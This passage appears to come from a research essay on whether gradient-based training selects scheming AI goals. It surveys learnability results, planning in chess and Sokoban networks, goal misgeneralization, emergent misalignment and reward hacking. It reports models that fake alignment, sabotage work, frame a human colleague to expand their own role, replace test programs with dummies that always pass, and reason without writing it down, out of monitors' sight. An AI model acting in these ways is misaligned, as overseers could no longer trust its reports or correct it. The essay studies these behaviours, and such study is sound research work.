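Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation scheming requires and how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal saves. A network might perform up to 10,000 computing steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well for strategic reasons takes ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters, so he thinks the extra computation is probably the larger effect. Checking whether it is safe to defect would require more computation, especially if people set traps. But a model with memory might not have to repeat the reasoning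 for each input, and Carlsmith warns that both effects could be negligible compared with those of ordinary training choices.

Belrose and Pope see further evidence against scheming in networks' bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to switch abruptly from good behaviour to bad when subtle cues showed that it could escape. They also describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

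But trained networks can respond sharply to small differences that matter for their task. To study a strong chess network, researchers looked for positions where a small change, such as adding or removing one piece, greatly altered its output but hardly affected a weaker network's. Chess training contains many positions where one piece decides the game. A schemer's training, however, may contain no real opportunities to escape, so it would not directly teach the network to respond to them. The schemer would have to work out the right response from more general knowledge, so low-frequency bias is still some evidence against a sudden switch.

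### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The engine combines the network with a hand-written search, but the network also plays well alone, choosing a move in one pass through 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a probe, a simple model trained on the network's internal activity, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on that move's target square had an unusually large effect on the network's output. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines of play. How it does this varies greatly with the position.

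This look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, chosen under similar rules. The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, but later layers increasingly favoured safe play over sacrifices and attacks. When they steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

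Gradient descent can therefore produce look-ahead that nobody specified. But Leela's training made this much easier, because the network learns to predict which moves the hand-written search will explore most. Its look-ahead is evidence that a network can absorb some of the results of search, but much weaker evidence that training on reward alone would produce search. The forgotten puzzles also fit Belrose and Pope's picture, in which behaviour comes from a mix of planning and learned habits.

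### Planning in Sokoban

Stronger evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned from reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Probes could decode the agent's planned routes from its internal activity, and these routes improved when it had more time to compute. Changing the activity in the final layer made the agent walk a longer route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%.

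Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified much of the planning procedure in the weights of a similar network. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the network's memory of its planned routes cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the rest of its memory.

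The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A table of memorised boards could not be scaled up this way. Training had found a reusable procedure, although the procedure needed adjusting by hand to work on the larger board.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective differs slightly from the reward, which penalises every step, while the values the network assigns to routes include no such penalty. It still usually picks shorter routes, but only because they connect to a target sooner. The experiments show that researchers can redirect the agent's plans, but not that its goal is stored separately from its planning machinery. None of them showed the same machinery pursuing an unrelated goal.

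*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the agent sometimes "paces", using the extra computation to let its plan settle, even though each step slightly lowers its reward. So slowness doesn't prevent an agent from learning to plan when planning improves its score enough.

These networks suit the game unusually well. They apply the same weights to every square and repeat their computation several times before each move, so they have the loops that an ordinary network lacks. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more conventional network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

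### Search on growing graphs

Transformers can also learn a general search procedure, but only under favourable conditions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next step from a start to a goal, given a list of one-way links between points. Randomly generated examples usually needed only a step or two of look-ahead, and a model trained on them failed when the goal was further away. A model searched almost perfectly when its training examples were balanced across distances and designed to rule out shortcuts that avoid searching. For each point, it stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, which could double the distance covered.

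As the graphs grew, however, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. Larger models did not reliably need less training to find the solution. The search algorithm is no longer to state for a large graph than for a small one, so its description length alone can't explain why it became harder to learn. (The models were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger ones might behave differently.)

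Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain one way training can miss a general solution. They trained transformers to decide which points in a graph with two-way links were connected. A two-layer model was almost perfect on random 20-point graphs like those in its training data, but almost always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten points. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle distances of up to 3^*L*, so two layers are enough for the nine steps from one end of a chain to the other.

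Training on graphs with distances beyond the model's capacity pushed it towards a rule of thumb that treats two points with many links as connected. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. A short general solution was available all along, but whether training found it depended on whether the examples favoured the shortcut.

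The shape of the graph also matters. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learn connectivity well on low-dimensional grids but poorly on higher-dimensional grids and on graphs made of many separate chains. In both hard cases, training on larger graphs helps more than enlarging the model.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how well models, from small transformers to pretrained language models, learn to plan within a single pass when they get feedback only on the final answer. The models learned to plan more steps ahead than earlier work had suggested, but fell far short of the 15 or more steps that even small transformers can manage when training starts with easier problems. The models can therefore carry out longer plans than they learn from feedback on final answers alone. For tasks like these, the obstacle is reaching the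 policy through training, and a policy's short description does not guarantee that training can reach it.

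## Second point of dispute: do intermediate steps, curricula and pretraining bring hard policies within reach?

The hardness theorems of position two also assume that the learner gets feedback only on final answers. Gradient descent fails to learn parities of many inputs when it sees the inputs and the right answer but no intermediate steps. Language models, however, train on a great deal of text in which people show their work, and many of them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. So gradient descent may be able to learn a policy that looks unlearnable in theory if training supplies more than answers.

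### Parity as a running total

Suppose the seven valve sensors read on, off, on, on, off, off, on. We can train a network to write down after each sensor whether the count so far is odd or even, instead of asking it for the answer straight away. Here it would write odd, odd, even, odd, odd, odd, even. Each word depends only on the word before it and on one sensor. If the sensor is on, the word changes, and otherwise it stays the same, so the network has only four cases to learn.

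With 50 sensors, learning an unknown parity directly means picking it out from about 10¹⁵ candidates, nearly all of which look equally bad. At the last step of the running total, the network receives 99 symbols (50 readings and 49 earlier totals) and has to find the two that matter. There are at most 4,851 possible pairs, and the data include the correct answer for this individual step. But mistakes accumulate, so a network that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of getting all 50 right.

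Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves a general version. A next-token predictor produces text one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. The theorem is that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset that can train a next-token predictor to approximate the function well. This is true even of a linear predictor, which only adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest score.

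This is surprising because a linear predictor cannot compute the parity of even two inputs in one step. It can do so with one extra token. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, the predictor first writes *c*, which is 1 if *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The parity is then *a* + *b* − 2*c*. The extra token acts like a hidden layer in an ordinary network. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed to learn a function its length complexity, and shows that one can trade it against other requirements. Earlier work used about *n* intermediate tokens for a parity of *n* inputs. A richer class of models needs only about log *n*, but takes more data or computation to train.

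In one of Malach's experiments, a network with 775 million parameters learned from worked examples to multiply two four-digit numbers. It did about as well as a transformer with seven billion parameters, although it lacked attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate different parts of a text.

The theorem assumes that the dataset spells out every step correctly, so whoever writes it must already know the procedure. This is consistent with pseudorandom functions being hard to learn, because a full record of the steps would show how the secret key is used. The theorem therefore covers only policies that somebody has demonstrated step by step.

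The steps must also be reliable. Under Malach's argument, each step can have an error rate of at most 0.02% if the chance of any mistake in 50 steps is to stay below 1%. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples need not grow with the length of the chain if the same rule applies at every step, as it does for parity.

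### Staircases and curricula

Some targets provide intermediate steps of their own. Write each sensor as +1 or −1 and compare the parity *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with the sum

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

The parity is uncorrelated with any single input or the product of any two, so learning part of it doesn't reduce the error. The sum is correlated with *x*₁, though not with *x*₂ or *x*₃, so gradient descent first makes the network depend on *x*₁. Once the network has a unit that depends on *x*₁, gradient descent can use the correlation with *x*₁*x*₂, and after that the one with *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Learning theorists call such a target a staircase. Its last term is as complicated as the parity, but gradient descent can reach it by learning the terms one at a time.

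Rewarding partial progress has the same effect. Guessing a 128-bit password without feedback takes about 10³⁸ tries. If the lock clicked after each correct leading bit, a few hundred tries would be more than enough. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, and so is any count of what optimal agents could do.

A curriculum builds the lower steps into the training data by starting with easier versions of a task. The best evidence on curricula comes from pseudorandom number generators. A linear congruential generator multiplies its current number by *a*, adds *c* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *m*. If *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, the number 7 is followed by 6, 1, 8 and 11. These numbers look irregular but alternate between odd and even. In binary, the last digit repeats every two numbers, the last two digits every four, and so on.

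In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue such sequences, then tested them on values of *a* and *c* that were not in the training data. The models succeeded for *m* up to 2³² when *m* stayed fixed, and up to 2¹⁶ when *m* was also new. They had learned to factorise *m* and to work digit by digit.

Permuted generators are harder because they scramble each number before outputting it. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* reports that a model trained on one type of permuted generator with *m* = 2¹⁶ made nearly perfect predictions when given 128 numbers. At *m* = 2²⁰, training from random weights stalled, and after 75,000 steps the model predicted the 640th number correctly only 4% of the time. A model that started with weights trained on *m* = 2¹⁸ avoided the stall and reached much higher accuracy.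 Mixing in a little data from the smaller generator helped further. The pretrained model had learned to group numbers by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, which also helped with the larger generator.

So pretraining can let a network learn a function that it does not learn from scratch with the same training budget. But these generators are not cryptographically secure, although the scrambling makes them harder to predict. The number of outputs the model had to see also grew as about √*m*/2, which is 1,024 for *m* = 2²². The version that the NumPy software library uses by default has *m* = 2¹²⁸, so if the trend continued, a model would need to see about nine quintillion outputs.

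### An irregular function learned from answers alone

The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it, adds one and halves the result if it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on what they call the long Collatz step, which starts from an odd number, goes up until it reaches an even one, and then halves until the result is odd again. The long step from 7 leads to 13, after three upward steps and one downward step. For 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 the answers are 13, 7, 13, 5 and 5, so knowing the answer for one input is little help in predicting the answer for the next.

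The models saw about 300 million pairs of inputs and answers, with inputs up to a trillion, and no intermediate steps. Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, each with numbers written in a different base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%, and it rose in jumps to the same few levels in every base:

| Accuracy | Examples of bases | Numbers of upward and downward steps the model handles |
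|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1 up, 1 down |
| 37% | 11 | also 2 up, 1 down |
| 55% | 5, 13, 19 | also 1 up, 2 down; 3 up, 1 down |
| 71% | 7, 21, 27 | also 1 up, 3 down; 2 up, 2 down; 4 up, 1 down |
| 99.7% | 16, 24, 32 | nearly all cases with up to about 8 up |

The last binary digits of the input determine the numbers of up and down steps. An input that ends in 001, for instance, always goes up once and down once. Even bases did better because they make these endings easier to read off. Once the numbers of steps are fixed, the answer is a linear formula. The function as a whole is irregular because it switches between many such formulas.

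The errors follow the same pattern. Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures, the model did the right calculation with the wrong number of steps. With odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly two, four or eight times the right one, because the model had stopped halving too early. For 13, stopping one halving early would give 10 instead of 5.

A convoluted map is therefore not always out of reach, even without intermediate steps. The long Collatz step resembles a staircase in that learning part of it already improves accuracy. A model that handles only the simplest case gets a quarter of all inputs right, and each new case adds to the score, whereas a model that uses only six of the seven bits in a parity does no better than chance. The models learned the common cases and missed the rare ones. The base-32 model was 99.7% accurate overall, but failed on every input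 with more than nine upward steps, about one input in 500. A model can thus have high average accuracy and still fail completely in a rare class of situations.

### Reinforcement learning after next-token training

In ordinary text, worked solutions are often much rarer than bare answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training transformers on the parity of 50 inputs. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training sequences included the running total, and the rest only the answer. After nearly 13 million sequences, the model was right only half the time when it always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the typical response grew from one symbol to 50.

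The model had already learned the running total before the switch. When it sampled tokens from its own probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got those answers right. It guessed the other answers and got half of them right, so its accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

Always choosing the most likely token hid this ability. Let *p* be the share of sequences that include the steps. Because the model can't predict the short answers, each has, as far as it can tell, an even chance of matching the first symbol of the running total. After writing that symbol, the model can stop, which has weight (1 − *p*)/2, or continue, which has weight *p*. Continuing is more likely only if *p* is above 1/3. The threshold in the experiments was close to this value, and Tsilivis and colleagues proved that it holds for a simplified model.

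In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each round keeps only the correct answers and trains on them. This keeps all the long answers but only half the short ones, so the odds in favour of a long answer double each round. Starting from 25%, the share of long answers rises to 40% in the first round, which takes it past the threshold, and then to 57% and 73%. If only one sequence in a million showed the steps, 20 rounds would bring the share to about half, provided each round drew enough samples to include some long answers. For the simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that training succeeds efficiently unless sequences showing the steps are exponentially rare.

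The same behaviour appeared in a small model that learned multiplication and in Llama models with eight billion parameters working on school and competition mathematics. However, when reinforcement learning started too early, the parity model sometimes wrote longer answers without learning to get them right.

The training data in these experiments already contained the running total, so reinforcement learning did not have to discover it. This reliance on the training data may not be much of a restriction for flexible policies. People often write about making plans, saving money and keeping a way out, so demonstrations of such behaviour are far from exponentially rare in the text that language models train on. This argument does not cover a strange plan that no human has ever described.

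### Hard problems that training barely improves

The doubling argument suggests that a few correct attempts are enough to get learning started. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems where they seemed not to be. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) They trained three small language models on mathematics and looked at the problems that each model had at first solved less than 10% of the time:

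| Model | Learned | Still below 10% despite correct attempts | No correct attempt seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because Chen and colleagues put a problem in either of the first two groups only if three separate training runs agreed.

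Several obvious remedies failed. Chen and colleagues made sure that every batch of eight attempts contained a correct one, relaxed the limits on how far each update could move the model, and added similar problems and simpler subproblems. The model learned the subproblems well but still did not solve the original problems.

One likely reason they found is that many of the correct attempts reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In one, the model described a solid as a flat square and still calculated its volume correctly as 32. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces a method that won't work again, whereas the doubling argument assumes that a successful method keeps succeeding. The gradients from these problems also had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on those did not carry over.

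In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest model and found that it did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones. They counted either 74 or 228 such problems, depending on how they combined the results of five training runs. The gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of hard problems, but part of this difference arose because hard problems supply fewer correct attempts to average over. Correcting for this reduced the ratio to 1.5. On this evidence, the model does learn the hard problems more slowly, but the cause is still unclear.

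A more basic obstacle is that some problems get no correct attempts, which leaves no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* describes this lack of signal as usual on hard problems, and adds that mixing in easy problems can make matters worse. A curriculum therefore does not guarantee success.

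More training before reinforcement learning seems to help. Chen and colleagues compared a Llama model with versions that had first trained on another 20 billion tokens. In those versions, the gradients of hard problems were more like those of other problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the hard problems then became learnable, and all their models were tiny by the standards of late 2026.

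### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers now deploy much larger systems as agents that work through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This answers part of the dispute, because gradient-based training evidently reaches policies that pursue a distant objective across many different situations, whatever learning theory shows about parities.

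These systems also depend less and less on written steps. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

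Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI link this ability to pretraining in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It improves as a model's perplexity falls, meaning the model becomes less uncertain about the next token in ordinary text. Some changes to the architecture also improve it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times, much as the Sokoban networks do.

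The hardness theorems limit what a model can learn from inputs and answers alone, not whether a trained model can solve a problem without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra was presumably trained on huge numbers of written solutions, so its results do not contradict the theorems. The results do suggest that a model can learn a skill from written steps and later use it without writing them out.

### What becomes reachable, and for which goals

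In the earlier example with one easy outcome and several hard ones, *p* was the probability that training finds a hard outcome when the reward requires it. The evidence of 2026 makes a tiny *p* implausible for outcomes that depend on general planning, tool use or following a long procedure. But *p* is still practically zero for a pseudorandom function with a well-protected key, because pretraining, curricula and reinforcement learning combined are still an efficient procedure.

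Even then, an agent that cannot learn a function can sometimes reach the same outcome another way. An agent that cannot guess a password might find it in an old email or persuade somebody to reset it. People have described these ordinary methods many times, and each step can succeed separately. Position two is thus much stronger as a claim about particular functions than about what a capable agent can achieve.

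None of this determines which goals the agent pursues. In the parity experiment, reinforcement learning doubled the odds of a long answer because long answers were right twice as often as short ones. In general, a round of such training multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by the ratio of their success rates. If an honest model and a schemer earn the same reward, that ratio is 1, and the odds stay where pretraining left them. Better planning would serve either model equally well. Unwritten reasoning may even remove one reason to expect honesty. Carlsmith thought training might select against schemers because they need extra reasoning, but the more reasoning a model can do in a single pass, the smaller the share that scheming would take up.

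## Third point of dispute: what trained models show about which goals are selected

Training can make a model better at planning without determining which goal it plans for. The positions lead to different predictions when several goals fit the training data equally well. If training picked at random from all the goals that fit, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, separate runs should end up with different and mostly strange goals. Limits on learning rule out goals that training can't reach, but they don't determine which of two easily reached goals a model learns. If the bias of training determines the goal, separate runs should tend to produce the same one, and someone who understood the bias could predict it, whether or not it was the intended goal.

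### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments on this used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agents mentioned earlier. Only the coin earned points, yet when the researchers moved it, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully dodging enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal.

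Defenders of counting arguments can point out that the agent learned something else even though the reward was correct. Critics can point out that the agents learned the same simple alternative in run after run, and that randomising the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by another team, reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level went on to find them anywhere.

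Each reading is right about a different claim. The experiment shows that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. It is also evidence against the idea that training selects goals at random, as the LessWrong reviewer argued.

The correction isn't always so easy. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then spread the cheese over an increasingly large region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, though the corner had by then become an unreliable place to look.

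Another result makes it less clear what to count, because counting goals means assuming that each agent has one. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

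A third game is closer to the worry about flexible policies. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In testing, when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It had come to treat a resource as an end in itself. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened because keys appeared more often than rewards and were correlated with them. That explanation relies on features of one training environment, not on how many other goals a key might serve.

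### Predicting preferences from training history

A larger experiment tested whether such preferences are predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and later trained some of them to find a second object. They then offered each agent a choice between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

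Training did not require an agent to have consistent preferences between objects that had never been its goal. But for agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young found that giving each object a single score predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. A feature that had been part of the first goal kept some of its value after training on the second goal, and an old preference could stop a new one from forming.

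They explain this with a small model of how training changes the value of each feature. In its simplest form, training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to the features they share, weighted by how readily the network learns each feature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that shape has a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1, and that training on a red cross gives it a value of 5. A black cross then has a value of 4 and a red diamond a value of 1. The odds of choosing the black cross over the red diamond are e^(4 − 1), or about 20 to 1, although each shares exactly one feature with the goal.

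The full model has 57 fitted numbers, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. The model predicted the agents' choices much better than a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse.

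However, the weights have to come from experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so in that maze it favoured colour over shape. No one could have predicted which feature an agent would favour in a given maze from the general claim that networks prefer simple features.

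### Bad advice on one subject or on all of them

Language models start with far more built-in preferences than a maze agent because they have learned from vast amounts of text. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48.

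Later experiments used bad medical, financial or sports advice. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by becoming a bad adviser on medicine alone or in general. The examples cover only medicine, so they can't favour either solution. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, in this comparison, the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the examples well for the size of the change it makes to the model, and stable if it still fits them after small disturbances. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text.

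This is unusually direct evidence about inductive bias, because both solutions fit the same examples and training still favours one of them. Based on the earlier comparison of programs, the reason may be that the narrow solution needs an extra check for whether a question is medical.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the preference by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They hoped some runs would settle on a different solution, but none fitted the training data as well while being meaningfully better aligned on other subjects. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have found the same solution.

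Nadaf asked whether the general solution uses something that the model already has. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. He identified a few directions in which the model's internal activity differed between the two runs, and these were much the same for four unrelated topics. Removing these directions throughout further training on bad examples cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model without further training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

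So the model had the capacity for broad misbehaviour before it was trained on the bad examples. But removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't turn a general solution into a narrow one. Nadaf also found that these directions are about seven times as steeply curved as random ones, whereas one might expect them to be unusually flat if broad misalignment filled a lot of weight space.

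Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples. The nearer a question was, the more harmful its answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to be evil produced no such consistent pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the effect.

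They also found that models trained on different bad data don't always change in the same way. Removing a medical model's own "misalignment direction" cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised that rate to 15.3%.

The disagreement is over whether the spread is explained by one shared structure or by many local similarities. This matters less for counting arguments, because either way researchers can predict much of the spread from the model as it was before it saw the bad examples. By contrast, a function drawn at random from all those that fit some medical examples would give arbitrary answers to everything else, as in the parody about overfitting.

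### When reward hacking spreads

Training by reward can produce a similar effect. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by stopping a program before its tests run so that none of them can fail. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

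Anthropic's researchers told a model about several reward hacks, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production systems and tested it on unrelated tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarises the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent across all the tests. The model sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned.

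One remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to hack, but the misalignment didn't spread to other behaviour. The hacks and the rewards were the same as before, so counting the goals that fit the rewards gives no reason to expect one added sentence to matter. The result makes sense if the model already associates cheating with being a bad character and the sentence breaks that link.

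Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how firmly the association is fixed. They first confirmed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that hacking spreads to other misbehaviour and that inoculation prompting prevents this. Then they tried to change the association in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Across training runs, combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

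Other documents did work. They linked hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that it is easier to add a new association than to override an old one. They suspect that the documents that backfired did so by strengthening the link between hacking and misbehaviour.

Reward hacking led to other misaligned behaviour less reliably when Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Among the models that learned to hack after training on synthetic documents, the average rate of misaligned behaviour was between 6% and 13%. Most of it came from a single test, in which the model can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. One model did so 65% of the time, while rates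 in other tests were often only a few per cent.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. They told their two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, nothing about the hacks and let them discover their own. One hack was to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models hacked more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but scored close to zero on the kinds of misalignment test that Anthropic had used. Rewarding hacking while forbidding it in the strongest terms might have taught the models to see themselves as disobedient, but it made no difference. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. In a comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, an OpenAI researcher says OpenAI found no sign of a misaligned persona in one of its own models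 that sometimes misbehaved.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a disposition. That is evidence against any simple rule that cheating in training makes a model malicious. It also doesn't support the view that training draws at random from all the models that could have earned the reward, since a model that keeps its old character and gains some tricks is hardly typical of them.

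### Putting a prior and selection together

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework that can include all of these considerations. In this framework, a motivation gains influence during training to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Its likelihood at the end of training also depends on a prior, which covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others.

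On their account, three kinds of model can do as well as possible under selection: schemers, fitness-seekers (which want reward or something closely tied to being selected), and models with a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour. A model with the intended motivation may do slightly worse than all of these if the reward is flawed, because it passes up rewards for behaviour that the developers didn't want.

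Selection can't distinguish between motivations that do equally well, so which of them emerges depends on the prior. Counting is one of several considerations that bear on the prior, and it favours schemers over fitness-seekers, as in Carlsmith's argument. Simplicity may favour both over a patchwork. Speed favours the patchwork, which needs less reasoning. Pretraining may favour the intended motivation if the pretraining data contains a lot about it. Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign numbers to any of these considerations.

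A small difference in reward can overcome a strong prior. Suppose the prior favours the intended motivation over a rival by 1,000 to 1, but the rival earns 1% more reward because of flaws in the scoring. If each round of training multiplies the odds by the ratio of rewards, as in the simple reinforcement learning described earlier, the odds become even after about 700 rounds. In practice, however, a model may never try the behaviour that would have earned more. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without finding some of the available hacks.

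The framework has acknowledged limits. If each update depends heavily on what the model has already learned, a static picture of selection won't predict much. Developers also test and retrain models, which tends to remove motivations that show up in tests but may not remove those of a competent schemer. A follow-up post from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the framework's most important omission is the effect of a model's own reflection on its goals.

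### Using simplicity bias to correct flawed feedback

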